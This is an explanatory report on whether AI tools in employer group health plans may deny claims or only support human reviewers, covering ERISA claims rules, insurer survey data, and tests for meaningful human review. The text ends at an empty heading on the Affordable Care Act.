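# Keeping AI in a decision-support role in group health claims, with human review of denials

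## How group health claims are decided and who answers for the decision

In a group health plan, an employer or union pays for medical care for workers and their families. Such plans are the most common form of health coverage for Americans under 65. About 165 million of them had coverage through an employer in 2023, according to *The Regulation of Private Health Insurance*, an overview from the health policy research organization KFF. Most private employers' plans come under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the federal law on employee benefits. A claim is a request that the plan pay for a particular service, such as an office visit, a drug or an operation.

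Companies that process claims have long used software to do it. They now also use artificial intelligence (AI), meaning models that find patterns in past claims or that read and write text. Those responsible for a plan therefore have to decide whether an AI tool may deny a claim by itself or only help a qualified person decide. The answer depends largely on the route a claim takes and on who has the authority to deny it at each step.

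### The path of one claim

When a worker's doctor orders an MRI for back pain, many plans pay for it only if they approve it beforehand, a step called prior authorization. The doctor's office sends a diagnosis code, a procedure code and usually some clinical notes to the claims administrator, which is the insurer or outside company that processes and decides claims for the plan.

The administrator checks eligibility, meaning whether the worker belongs to the plan and whether the plan covers this kind of imaging. According to the Department of Labor's *Benefit Claims Procedure Regulation FAQs*, the federal claims rules cover an eligibility question only when it is part of a claim for benefits. A general inquiry about coverage does not start the claims process.

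The next step is medical necessity, the plan's test of whether a treatment is clinically appropriate enough to be covered. For a back pain scan, a guideline might require that the patient has already tried physical therapy or has a warning sign such as weakness in a leg. A person or software compares the notes with the guideline, and the administrator approves the scan, asks for more information or refuses.

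After a worker has an approved scan, the imaging center sends a bill, and the claim goes through the system again. The system rechecks eligibility, since people change jobs. It then applies coding edits, which are automated checks that compare the codes on the bill with one another and with the plan's payment rules. An edit might stop a duplicate bill or combine two charges that the plan pays as one. The administrator applies the price it has negotiated with the imaging center, subtracts the worker's deductible and copayment, and pays the rest. The ERISA Advisory Council's *Group Health Plan Claims and Appeals* (2024) records that doctors' and patients' representatives told the Council, which advises the Labor Department, that plans sometimes authorize a service and later refuse to pay for it. The Council recommended a rule that would hold plans to their documented approvals.

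A worker whose claim is denied can appeal within the plan, which can require no more than two appeals before a lawsuit. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 added external review, in which an entity independent of the plan examines the denial. The worker can also sue under ERISA, but can generally recover only the benefit itself. Karen Handorf, a lawyer for plan participants, urged the Council to support damages for people whose health suffers from a wrongful denial.

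Few people formally appeal a denied claim. The Council relied on a 2023 KFF survey in which 18% of insured adults reported a denied claim in the past year, and only about 15% of those filed a formal appeal. The low appeal rate does not prove that the other denials were wrong. Witnesses from National Employee Benefits Administrators, a company that processes claims mainly for union-employer plans, said that some denials cost the patient nothing and that others are resolved by a phone call that corrects a code. But for most people with denied claims, the initial decision is the only formal one, so a safeguard that applies only on appeal does not protect them.

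### Before, during and after care

The Labor Department's claims regulation (*Claims procedure*, current eCFR text) divides group health claims into pre-service and post-service claims. A claim is pre-service if the plan requires advance approval as a condition of payment, as with the prior authorization request for the scan. The plan has 15 days to decide a pre-service claim, or 72 hours if it is urgent. All other group health claims are post-service, including the bill for a scan that needed no approval, and the plan has 30 days to give notice if it denies one. The plan may extend the 15-day or 30-day period once, by up to 15 days, for reasons beyond its control.

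Concurrent review happens during treatment. If the scan leads to twelve approved sessions of physical therapy and the administrator stops paying after eight, the regulation treats the cut as a denial. The plan must warn the patient early enough for the patient to appeal and get a decision before payment stops.

Wrongly refusing a scan beforehand can mean that the patient never has it, while wrongly refusing the claim afterwards leaves the patient or the imaging center with the bill. An administrator also has less time to find a suitable specialist for an urgent request, which must be answered within 72 hours, than for a bill, which allows 30 days.

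### What counts as a denial

The legal term for a denial is "adverse benefit determination", which is broader than the everyday word. The regulation applies it to any "denial, reduction, or termination of" a benefit and to any failure to "make payment (in whole or in part)" for one. The reason can be that the person was ineligible, that the treatment was experimental, or that a reviewer found it medically unnecessary.

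People overlook that paying only part of a claim can be an adverse benefit determination, just as refusing to pay for an MRI is. If an edit changes the MRI's billing code to that of a cheaper scan and the plan pays $400 instead of $900, the plan has made an adverse benefit determination, though the worker may see only a puzzling line on a statement. The Council remarked that some "denials" in the available data are just correctly applied deductibles or copayments.

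This breadth matters to any employer that wants a person to review every denial. A witness for AHIP, the health insurers' trade association, estimated that plans deny about 4% of claims, and the Council understood that Americans submit more than a billion claims a year. Together, these figures imply at least 40 million denials a year, though the first comes from a survey of AHIP's own members and the second is only an order of magnitude. Many of these denials would involve coding or enrollment and require no clinical judgment. An employer could spare reviewers that work by promising human review only for denials based on medical necessity, but software could then deny claims on other grounds.

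### Who pays and who decides

Employers provide coverage in two main ways. In an insured plan, the employer buys a policy and the insurer pays the claims. In a self-funded plan, the employer pays claims from its own or the plan's money and usually hires an administrator to process them. These administrators are often insurance companies, so workers may be unable to tell from their membership cards which kind of plan they have. Large employers favor self-funding because they can spread the risk over many people, and most workers with employer coverage are in self-funded plans, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026).

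| | Insured plan | Self-funded plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost of claims | The insurer, in return for a premium | The employer or the plan |
| Who usually makes the initial decision | The insurer | The hired administrator |
| Who usually decides internal appeals | The insurer | The administrator, the employer's own committee or a board of trustees, depending on the plan document |
| Which law applies | State insurance law and ERISA | Chiefly ERISA; most state insurance law does not reach the plan |

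In an insured plan, the insurer decides claims that it pays with its own money. In a self-funded plan, the administrator decides claims that the employer pays, so the employer saves money when the administrator refuses one. In both arrangements, the decision-maker either gains from a refusal or has a financial tie to a party that does.

Under ERISA, responsibility falls on fiduciaries, the people or companies with discretion over a plan's administration or assets. They must act prudently and solely in participants' interest, and they must monitor the vendors they hire, so an employer that delegates claims to an administrator still has to oversee it. But KFF reported in May 2026 that fiduciary standards had rarely been applied to employer health plans, and that no enrollees had yet won a suit against an employer over such duties.

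Section 503 of ERISA requires every plan to give written notice of the specific reasons for a denial, in language the participant can understand, and to offer a "full and fair review" by the "appropriate named fiduciary". The plan document assigns that role to a person, committee or company. The employer may keep it or give it to the administrator. Two of the Council's witnesses had managed a self-funded plan that decided the last level of appeal itself, often with help from outside medical reviewers. The Labor Department has not yet said what a full and fair review requires when an administrator uses AI.

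Administrators do not always accept that they are fiduciaries. Handorf told the ERISA Advisory Council that they avoid accountability by describing their work as "ministerial", meaning clerical and without discretion. The Council agreed with her about claim decisions that involve discretionary clinical judgment, and asked the Labor Department to make clear that an insurer or administrator acts as a fiduciary when making them. The recommendation does not bind the department. Until regulators or courts settle the point, a worker who is denied a scan can find that the employer holds the administrator responsible, while the administrator cites the plan's terms.

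### Where software enters

Software can affect the back-pain claim at every stage, and the oldest kind works by fixed rules. A programmer writes a rule that the plan pays for one such scan in a given period, or that a bill without a diagnosis code goes back to the sender. The program then gives the same answer every time, and anyone who has the rule can check the result. Most coding edits work this way, as do the decision trees that administrators have used for years to approve treatment.

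Predictive models learn from the outcomes of past claims to estimate how a new one should come out, so nobody writes the rule in advance. In *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, a staff report for the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organization of state insurance regulators, one insurer described a model that either approved an authorization request or passed it to a person for ordinary review, and was never meant to deny one. Other insurers were exploring models that pick out bills at risk of overpayment or underpayment and send them to an examiner. Predictive models carry over flaws in the records they learned from. KFF cites research in which algorithms used patients' past health costs as a stand-in for medical need, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients, who often had lower costs because they had less access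 to care.

Language models, which read and generate text, suit the paperwork around a claim. Insurers told the NAIC about tools that pull facts from scanned records for a clinician to check and tools that fill in authorization requests, and at least one insurer was exploring AI summaries of clinical notes. The insurers did not always say what type of model they meant. Doctors and patients use these tools too. The doctor may have used one to draft the notes that accompany the scan request and suggest the billing codes, and if the plan denies the request, the worker can use another to write the appeal letter.

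The witnesses from National Employee Benefits Administrators said that claims decisions had become more consistent as their industry automated them. They have a commercial interest in that view, and the Council had little data to test it, but it is plausible for bills with a standard code and a fixed price. Steve Butterfield of the Leukemia & Lymphoma Society worried about people with blood cancers, who often need treatment that would be unusual for others of their age. A system that judges by what is typical may get their claims wrong.

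### How many insurers use AI

The NAIC report gives the most detailed count of insurers' AI use. Of the 93 companies that took part in its survey, 78 (84%) said they used AI or machine learning. Regulators in 16 states sent the survey in October 2024 to insurers with more than $250 million in premiums nationwide and business in one of those states, and to others with a significant share of a state's market. Answers were due by January 22, 2025, so the results may well understate present use.

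That figure covers AI use "in some capacity" (NAIC, 2025), and the survey asked about advertising, pricing and fraud detection as well as claims. Its definition of AI included generalized linear models, a long-established statistical technique, but excluded algorithms that follow fixed rules. An insurer could therefore deny claims in bulk through a fixed rule and truthfully report that it used no AI.

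The figures for denials are far lower. The report's summary says that 12% of companies use AI to deny prior authorizations, but the underlying answers show a smaller share. Of the 76 insurers in the individual market, where people buy their own policies, nine said they were using, planning to use or exploring AI to review requests for denial. Four of the nine had a system in operation, and five were still at the research stage.

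The group-market counts for employer coverage come from a memo by Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*. These counts also combine current use of AI with planned use and exploration.

| Reviewing prior authorization requests with AI | Small-group insurers (67) | Large-group insurers (66) |
|---|---|---|
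| For approval | 47 | 45 |
| For denial | 7 | 5 |

Insurers were thus much more willing to let AI approve coverage than deny it, or at least they told regulators so. The states had agreed not to use the answers to judge compliance with the law, which gave companies less reason to slant them. The numbers still need careful reading, because companies evidently interpreted the questions differently. In one table, 18 companies reported AI in operation for prior authorization, while in another, 29 individual-market insurers reported it in operation for approvals alone.

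For an employer, the survey has two larger gaps. It covered only insured products, so it left out the self-funded plans that most covered workers belong to, although many of the same companies run those plans. Its question about denials covered only prior authorization, but a reduced payment after the scan is also an adverse benefit determination. Humphreys reports that 21 large-group insurers were using, planning to use or exploring AI to analyze the coding of outpatient medical claims, and that 16 were doing so to decide eligibility for benefits. The memo does not include the number of those tools that can reduce or refuse a payment.

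## What separates assisting with a claim from deciding it

Insurance executives say publicly that their AI does not deny claims, as most companies also told state regulators in the survey. David Cordani, the chief executive of Cigna, told a House committee in early 2026 that AI is "never used for a denial", according to KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*. UnitedHealth Group's chief financial officer told reporters much the same in July, according to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*.

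Such statements can be accurate without showing how much of the decision a person made. McDermott Will & Schulte's *AI in employer-sponsored group health plans* (2025), a law firm's advice to employers, recommends limiting AI tools to a "decision-support role", with people keeping the final authority. That standard is weak by itself because someone with final authority can still approve every denial the software proposes without opening a file.

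### Grades of automation

An administrator could automate the request for a back-pain MRI to six different degrees.

| Grade | What happens to the request | Who exercises judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving records | Software finds the clinical notes, the plan terms and the guideline | The reviewer |
| Summarizing records | Software condenses the notes into a paragraph | The reviewer, though on facts the software selected unless the reviewer opens the notes |
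| Approving clear cases | Software approves requests that meet set criteria and sends the rest to people | For approvals, whoever set the criteria; for denials, the reviewer |
| Recommending denial | Software reports that the request fails the guideline, and a reviewer works out the answer | The reviewer, if the reviewer examines the claim independently |
| Denying after sign-off | Software prepares a denial that takes effect once a person approves it | The person, if that person examined the claim; otherwise nobody, for this patient |
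| Denying with no person involved | Software issues the denial | Nobody, for this patient |

Software that denies a claim by itself applies judgments that people made earlier, when they wrote its rules or chose the past claims it learned from. Those people considered what patients with back pain usually need, but nobody considered whether this worker, with these symptoms, needs a scan.

Even the lowest grades can shape a denial, because the person making the judgment may be working from incomplete facts. If a retrieval tool misses the physical therapist's notes, the request will seem to fail a guideline that requires therapy first. If a summary omits the weakness in the worker's leg, a reviewer who reads only the summary may refuse a scan that the full notes would have justified.

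Software that recommends a denial can look the same on a reviewer's screen as software that decides the denial and has the reviewer sign off. Which one is happening depends on what the reviewer does before signing off, so it cannot be determined from an administrator's description of its software.

### Tests for whether a person decided

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that most of the state legislation he had seen would require a human to sign off on AI's proposals but did not specify what signing off means. He expects people to grow lazy over time and approve whatever the computer suggests.

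California's privacy regulator has written a more exact definition, though for businesses' automated decisions generally and not for health claims. As Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the rule, a decision has "human involvement" only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the technology's output, analyzes that output along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Decisions that meet this standard are exempt from the rules, according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, so businesses have a reason to claim that theirs do. National Law Review's *California's ADMT Regulations* (2026) gives January 1, 2027 as the effective date.

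The California definition is a good start for a health plan, but it leaves out time and does not require reasons. A fuller set of tests would cover four things.

The reviewer must have seen the clinical notes and the plan's terms, not only a score or a summary. An administrator can check this in its system logs, which should show whether the reviewer opened the file.

The reviewer also needs enough time to disagree. Gail Miller, a physician who worked for the review company EviCore, told ProPublica that her supervisor required at least 15 cases an hour, or one every four minutes, and that she often reviewed requests from outside her specialty. Four minutes may be enough for a request with one page of notes, but not for reading forty pages about a patient with cancer and looking for the detail that makes the case unusual. This is one former employee's account, but an employer can ask any administrator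 how many cases its reviewers must complete an hour.

Reviewers need the authority to overrule the software in practice as well as on paper. A nurse who needs a supervisor's permission each time, or who scores worse at her annual review for overruling it, will do so less often than she thinks she should.

Finally, the reviewer should give reasons that do more than repeat the software's output. Unlike the other tests, this one is evidence of a decision rather than a condition for one, because a physician who reads the whole file and agrees with the software may have little to add. But a good reason will usually include a detail about the patient, such as the date therapy ended. A reviewer whose reasons match the software's wording in thousands of cases probably did not decide those cases.

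### A tool that never denies

EviCore, which Cigna owns, reviews requests for imaging, heart procedures and other specialized care for more than 100 insurers. Its algorithm can approve a request but not deny one. Nurses and doctors review the requests it does not approve, and only a doctor can issue a final denial. As designed, this is the arrangement most advocates of human review want.

ProPublica and the Capitol Forum investigated EviCore, relying on internal documents and former employees, most of them anonymous. EviCore's algorithm scores each request on its chance of approval, and the company chooses the score below which a request goes to a reviewer. Five former employees said that EviCore could increase denials by adjusting the algorithm.

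Suppose 1,000 scan requests arrive. Of these, 600 score 95% or higher, 300 score between 75% and 95% and average 85%, and 100 score below 75% and average 60%. If the scores are accurate and only requests below 75% go to review, reviewers will see 100 requests and deny about 40. If the company raises the threshold to 95%, they will see 400 and deny about 85. The reviewers and medical guidelines are the same in both cases, and all 85 denials could pass the four tests above.

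The extra 45 denials may be correct. If the guideline excludes those scans, the lower threshold was letting through requests that the plan does not cover. Cigna, replying for EviCore, said that it used algorithms only to speed up approval of appropriate care and that its reviews reduced waste. Still, the person who sets the threshold decides, without ever seeing a file, which patients face a possible denial.

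Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners, which handles billing for hospitals and doctors, told TechTarget that technology "determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway". Her employer's clients profit from approvals, but the former EviCore staff described the same process from the insurers' side. One of them said that human reviewers could catch gray areas the algorithm might miss, and that a client would increase its denial rate this way.

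An employer should therefore be careful about what it asks people to review. Requiring a person to decide each denial protects patients from automatic refusals, but having people also review requests that software would have approved is likely to produce more refusals.

Money and complaints also affect routing. Under some of its contracts, EviCore takes on the cost of claims and keeps some or all of what it saves. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that changing the number of manual reviews did not seem to violate any standard, but he doubted that a company paid this way would review requests objectively. EviCore said that the teams who develop its algorithms and deal with clients work separately from its reviewers. ProPublica also found that when employer plans complain about high rejection rates, insurers can ask EviCore to approve more requests. Employers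 who know about the threshold therefore have some influence over it. Sutter wants insurers to publish separate denial rates for requests that the software routes to reviewers and requests that it does not, and an employer could ask for the same breakdown for its own plan.

### A predicted discharge date

Suppose a worker goes to a rehabilitation facility after a stroke, and a model predicts from similar patients that she will be ready to leave after 14 days. The administrator expects its staff to keep stays close to the prediction. Plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege something similar about a tool called nH Predict.

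A nurse employed by the administrator may read the patient's notes every day and have formal authority to extend the stay. But if her manager measures her by how closely stays match the model's predictions, every extension counts against her. She meets the test of seeing the record but not the test of authority, so in practice the prediction determines the length of the stay.

The legal position depends on when the prediction takes effect. If the administrator approved 20 days and stops paying after 14, the cut is a denial, like the cut to the physical therapy sessions. If the administrator approved only 14 days at the start because of the prediction, there may be no denial. The Department of Labor says that a plan need not send a formal notice when care simply reaches the end of the approved period. The plan makes an adverse benefit determination only if the patient or her doctor requests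 more days and the plan refuses. A family that does not know to ask may take her home on day 14 without ever receiving a denial.

A rule about denials does not fully control a tool that sets the length of an approval. Both the person who approves the first 14 days and the person who considers an extension should have to judge the patient's needs.

### A denial letter written before anyone reads the file

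Language models make denial letters easy to draft, but drafting is clerical work only if a physician has already decided the claim. A model is assisting when a physician reads the file, concludes that a scan is unnecessary and then asks the model to put the reasons into plain English. If the model writes the letter before the physician opens the case, the physician is reviewing the model's conclusion.

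The claims regulation (current eCFR text) requires the notice of a medical necessity denial either to explain the clinical judgment, "applying the terms of the plan to the claimant's medical circumstances", or to offer that explanation free on request. A letter drafted in advance describes a clinical judgment that no clinician has yet made. The physician may then make that judgment, or may delete the draft. But neither the patient nor the employer can tell from the finished letter whether a physician made the judgment it describes.

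An administrator can avoid the problem by having the physician record a decision and a short reason before the system generates any letter. This takes perhaps a minute per denial and creates a record that an auditor can compare with the letter.

### A coding edit with no clinical question

When an automated edit cuts the payment for a scan from $900 to $400, nobody reviews the claim, so the decision fails every test. Whether that matters depends partly on who owes the remaining $500.

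If the imaging center can bill the worker for the difference, the reduction is an adverse benefit determination. But many centers have contracts with the insurer that forbid such billing. In that case, the Department of Labor treats a disagreement over the $500 as a contract matter between the center and the insurer, outside the claims rules, as long as it doesn't affect the worker's right to benefits, so a promise of human review for every adverse benefit determination would not cover the edit.

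Where the worker does owe the difference, the value of human review depends partly on whether the edit relies on a medical assumption. If the edit only applies a fee schedule to an undisputed code, a reviewer could do no more than check the arithmetic. Another edit might reduce payment for an emergency room visit because the final diagnosis was minor. But a patient who came in with chest pain and left with a diagnosis of heartburn did not know that beforehand, and whether the visit needed a full examination is a clinical question, even if the claims system treats it as a coding matter.

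### Which denials need a person

The simplest promise an employer could make is that a person will review every adverse benefit determination, but read literally, that covers far more claims than anyone intends. The Department of Labor says a plan makes an adverse benefit determination when it pays less than the full bill because of a copayment or deductible, even if it pays exactly what it owes. For example, a plan makes one when it pays $120 of a $150 office visit because the worker has a $30 copayment.

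The department had a good reason for this reading: it wanted patients to receive a notice and a chance to appeal in case the plan had applied the wrong copayment. It was not requiring a person to calculate the copayment. But a plan that uses the same legal term to decide which claims a person must review will include all of these claims. If there are 50,000 a year and each takes two minutes, the reviews would take nearly 1,700 hours, most of a year for one employee, who would find very little to correct. Worse, the administrator would spread the same reviewers across all of these claims, leaving less attention for the difficult ones.

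McDermott Will & Schulte's suggested contract term has a similar problem. It would have a human clinician review and decide "any claim denials", but a nurse has no special skill in calculating deductibles or deciding whether a stepchild counts as a dependent.

One narrower scope would cover only denials that involve medical judgment. The regulation's rules on appeals already use such a category, for denials based "in whole or in part on a medical judgment", including decisions that a treatment is experimental or not medically necessary. Another narrower scope would cover every discretionary denial, meaning one where the plan's terms and the facts leave room for more than one reasonable answer. Some common denials would fall under one scope but not the other.

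| Reason for the denial or reduction | Every adverse benefit determination | Medical judgment only | Every discretionary denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductible correctly applied | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Care after a recorded end of coverage | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Scan not medically necessary | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Clinical notes missing | Covered | Unclear | Covered, if someone must judge whether the file is sufficient |
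| Dispute over whether a stepchild is a dependent | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Emergency visit paid at a lower level because of the diagnosis | Covered, if the patient owes the difference | Unclear | Covered |

Missing information is the most important unclear case. EviCore told ProPublica that it most often denies requests because doctors leave out necessary information. The Department of Labor allows a plan to deny a claim for insufficient information without first taking extra time to ask for it. An administrator could therefore classify many of its denials as incomplete paperwork and let software issue them, even though someone often has to understand a doctor's notes to decide whether they are sufficient. The words "in whole or in part" would cover many of these denials if read broadly, but administrators would decide whether to read them that way.

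The medical judgment scope is easier to apply, since it comes from an existing rule and identifies the reviewer's profession. The discretionary scope fits the purpose better, because a mistaken decision about a dependent can harm a family as much as one about surgery. Its weakness is the word "discretionary". Administrators already describe much of their work as ministerial, and they would have the same reason to do so here.

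A plan can reduce that problem by listing the denials that software may issue alone, such as payment reductions for cost-sharing and denials of care received after the recorded end of coverage, and requiring a person to decide all others. A clinician would decide the medical questions and a trained claims examiner the rest. If the worker disputes the facts behind a listed denial, perhaps because the employer recorded the wrong end date, a person would take over. For the listed denials, the plan could rely on periodic audits, which the department names as one way to verify that a plan decides similar claims consistently.

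### Why approvals are different

The argument for automating approvals but not denials begins with the fact that a doctor has already judged the care worthwhile, usually after examining the patient, by the time a request reaches the plan. Software that approves the request leaves that judgment in place, but software that denies it overrides the judgment without another professional having considered the patient.

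The plan can also find its mistakes more easily than the patient can. It pays for every wrongful approval, so it has the bills and can audit a sample of them. A patient whom the plan wrongly refuses has to suspect an error and appeal, often while ill. AcademyHealth's evidence review, *Prior Authorization Reform* (2026), reports that patients and doctors appealed only 11.5% of denials in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. Of those appeals, 80.7% succeeded. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the success rate is a poor guide to the remaining denials. A federal audit of a random sample, which gives a better estimate, found that 13% of denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Employer plans publish almost no comparable data.

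Federal rules also treat denials and approvals differently. A plan must give specific reasons for a denial, but the Department of Labor notes that the regulation does not specify what an approval notice must contain. A plan need not send any notice when it pays a bill for past care in full.

One objection is that approvals can do harm too. In a self-funded plan, money wasted on useless care comes from the same source as everyone else's benefits. An unnecessary back scan can also hurt the patient if it shows a harmless abnormality that leads to an operation. A doctor's judgment deserves less weight when the doctor profits from the service.

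AcademyHealth reports that traditional Medicare, which mostly pays without prior review, spent about $250 million on skin substitutes, a type of wound covering, in 2019 and more than $10 billion in 2024. Medicare Advantage plans, which restricted the products, spent about 93% less on them for clinically similar patients. When Medicare began to require approval for repeated nonemergency ambulance rides, spending on those rides fell by 77%, and a study of 1.7 million patients found no worsening in the measures of health and access that it tracked. AcademyHealth concludes that any system that screens care will block some that patients need, but that without screening, insurers will pay for some unnecessary care.

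These figures strongly support screening, but they do not show that software should issue the denials, since the studies compared review with no review and did not test who made the final decision. There is some reason to think that a human decision would preserve most of the savings. According to AcademyHealth, prior authorization has its largest effect through requests that doctors never submit, because they expect a refusal or lack time for the paperwork. A plan that has a clinician decide the remaining denials keeps that deterrent. It also keeps the resulting harm to patients, because a reviewer cannot approve care that a doctor never requested.

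Medicare has been testing such a combination since January 2026 in WISeR, a six-state trial in which AI helps review selected services, including skin substitutes, and licensed clinicians make any decision to deny. Having clinicians decide denials has not ended the criticism. TechTarget reports that critics object to the trial's low approval rates and to incentives that may favor denial.

The objection does justify limits on automatic approval. Software can safely approve a routine scan that meets a clear guideline, where a mistake costs the plan a few hundred dollars. It should not approve a product with a history of fraud, or an operation with serious risks, just because the request scores well. The plan can send every request for those services to a clinician and accept the delay. For the rest, reviewers can check a random sample of the automatic approvals, and the plan can tighten the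 criteria if they find too many errors.

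## What federal claims rules say about who reviews a denial

Under the federal claims regulation, a worker who appeals the denial of a scan gets a fresh review by a different person. If the denial involved medical judgment, the new reviewer must consult a qualified health professional. These protections apply only on appeal. The regulation does not expressly require a person, let alone a clinician, to make the first denial.

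An employer that wants people to decide first denials therefore probably goes beyond the federal minimum. Administrators who let software deny claims still take a legal risk, because some of the regulation's wording assumes a human decision-maker and courts may give less weight to a denial that no person considered.

The Labor Department wrote the current rules to carry out section 503 of ERISA, as it explained in the Federal Register's *Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974* (2000). The rules apply to both insured and self-funded plans, though some union-negotiated plans may instead use the grievance and arbitration procedure in their labor contract.

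### Whether the deadlines leave time for a person

Administrators sometimes need an answer within hours, which is a practical argument for letting software give it. The regulation (current eCFR text) sets these limits:

| Type of claim | First decision | Decision on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Pre-service, not urgent | 15 days, plus one extension of up to 15 days | 30 days, or 15 days for each of two appeals |
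| Post-service | 30 days for a denial, plus one extension of up to 15 days | 60 days, or 30 days for each of two appeals |
| Request to extend urgent treatment already under way | 24 hours, if the request comes at least 24 hours before the approved treatment ends | 72 hours |
| Plan's decision to cut short approved treatment | Early enough for the patient to appeal first | Before the cut takes effect |

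The ERISA Advisory Council's report mistakenly gives the time limits for appeals, 30 days for pre-service claims and 60 days for post-service claims, as the limits for first decisions. A plan that relied on these figures would allow itself twice as long for first decisions as the regulation normally does.

A plan's time to decide starts running when a claim arrives, even if the claim is incomplete, but the regulation lets the plan wait for missing records. For an urgent request, the plan has 24 hours to ask for what it needs, and the patient gets at least 48 hours to supply it. The plan must then decide within 48 hours of receiving the information or of the patient's deadline, whichever comes first. For other claims, a plan that takes an extension because information is missing must give the patient at least 45 days to send it, and the plan's time to decide stops running until the patient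 responds.

The 15-day deadline rarely prevents human review of an ordinary scan request, because a reviewer can find 20 minutes in that time if the administrator employs enough reviewers. Urgent requests are harder, especially when one arrives on a Friday night and concerns a rare cancer. The Council recommended shortening the 72-hour limit wherever possible, after patient advocates and the American Medical Association testified that it was too long for some treatment decisions. A shorter limit would help patients but leave less time to find a suitable specialist. Automatically approving the clear cases would ease that conflict by freeing the available clinicians to review requests that might be denied.

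### What the plan must do on appeal

A worker has 180 days to appeal. She can send new records, such as a letter from her physical therapist, and the plan must consider them. The regulation also sets three requirements that affect the use of software.

The review must not "afford deference to the initial adverse benefit determination." The reviewer must decide whether the scan meets the plan's terms, not just whether the first denial was reasonable. If a model recommended the first denial and the appeal reviewer runs the request through the same model and adopts the result, the reviewer has arguably deferred to the first decision, although the regulation does not mention software.

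The appeal must go to a named fiduciary who neither made the first denial nor works under the individual who did. If a nurse denied a scan, for example, neither she nor an assistant who reports to her can review the appeal.

If the denial was based even partly on a medical judgment, the fiduciary must consult a health care professional with appropriate training and experience in the relevant field of medicine. The regulation defines such a professional as a physician or other practitioner who is licensed, accredited or certified under state law. The plan cannot use a professional it consulted on the first denial, or that professional's subordinate.

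The duty to consult a health care professional is the regulation's clearest requirement for human involvement, because no state licenses software to practice medicine. But the plan does not have to follow the professional's advice, so a committee of human resources managers could listen to a radiologist, disagree and uphold the denial. The regulation does not specify how much of the file the professional must read, so a hurried consultation could meet its wording. A family disputing whether a stepchild counts as a dependent has no right to a professional's opinion, since the question is not medical.

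The plan must identify any medical expert whose advice it obtained on the denial, even if it did not rely on that advice. If a worker asks for the name and receives none, it may mean that no medical expert advised on the first denial.

### The gap at the first decision

The regulation's provisions on first decisions cover deadlines and the contents of notices, but they do not require a plan to consult a professional, as it must on appeal. The Council noted this gap in its report. A plan could let software deny the MRI on the day the request arrives, without involving a clinician, and then offer an appeal that meets every requirement above. Since few people appeal, most medical denials never reach the stage where a clinician must take part.

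To fill the gap, a participant's lawyer could turn to a general provision in the regulation that forbids a plan to administer its procedures in a way that "unduly inhibits or hampers" the processing of claims. The lawyer might argue that a plan hampers claims if it denies them in bulk and leaves patients to appeal. But the regulation's examples are much narrower. They include charging a fee to file a claim, and denying payment for lack of prior approval when the patient was unconscious and could not have sought it. A court might extend the rule to careless automation, but it would have to go well beyond those examples.

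### Whether "individual" means a human being

The argument that the regulation already requires a human decision starts from the word "individual". The appeal rule refers to "the individual who made the adverse benefit determination" and to that individual's subordinates. Courts usually take "individual" to mean a human being. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the federal appeals court for patent cases relied on that meaning in holding that an AI system cannot be an inventor under the Patent Act. If every denial has an individual who made it, a denial by software alone does not fit the regulation.

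The phrase is weak because it only identifies who may not hear the appeal. A school might bar the teacher who graded an exam from deciding a complaint about the grade. That rule assumes that teachers grade exams, but it does not forbid the school to grade them by machine. Similarly, if no individual made the first denial, the appeal rule disqualifies nobody, and the plan can easily comply.

The regulation's definition of an urgent claim provides better support. Ordinarily, "an individual acting on behalf of the plan" decides whether delay could seriously jeopardize the patient, using the judgment of a sensible layperson. If a physician who knows the patient's condition has determined that the claim is urgent, the plan must accept that. The regulation thus gives an individual a task at the first stage of a claim, and a plan that lets software alone classify requests as routine has a weak legal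 position. But the task is limited to deciding urgency and requires no medical training.

Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, has a rule that fits the argument more closely. KFF notes that Medicaid's managed care regulations require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make any decision to deny services, though they do not mention AI. In that rule, "individual" applies to the denial itself. A different agency wrote it, so the contrast does not prove what the Labor Department intended, but it does show that the department could easily have required a human decision if it had meant to.

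When the Department of Labor wrote the ERISA regulation, it probably assumed that people would make most contested decisions. But that assumption does not prohibit automated ones, and under the current text an administrator has the better argument that a first denial does not require human review.

### Consistency as an argument for software

Supporters of automation can point to another part of the same regulation, which requires a plan's procedures to include safeguards "designed to ensure and to verify" that decisions follow the plan documents. Where appropriate, the safeguards must also ensure that the plan applies its terms consistently to "similarly situated claimants".

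People are often inconsistent. Two nurses can read the same notes about back pain and disagree on whether the patient has tried enough physical therapy, and one nurse can be stricter on Friday than on Monday. A program with fixed rules would treat the same notes the same way each time. On this view, a plan that insists on human decisions adds a requirement that isn't in the regulation and makes it harder to decide claims consistently, which the regulation does require.

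The argument is strong for decisions that depend on a few undisputed facts, such as the price of a standard code. It is weaker for medical decisions, because someone first has to establish which patients are similarly situated. If two workers request the same scan with the same diagnosis code, but one worker's notes mention leg weakness, software that reads only the codes will err by treating them alike. A program that misreads the plan's terms will apply the mistake to everyone, which breaches the duty to follow the plan documents.

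Consistency also depends on the kind of software. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and its answers may change when the vendor updates it. A plan that relies on one for consistency would have to test it by running the same cases repeatedly.

A plan can use software to check consistency without letting it decide claims. A clinician could decide the scan request, and software could then compare a proposed denial with the plan's past decisions and flag it if similar patients received approval. The clinician would have to explain the difference or change the answer. This would meet the duty to verify at least as well as automatic denial, because somebody would look into the discrepancies.

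### What the Affordable Care Act added

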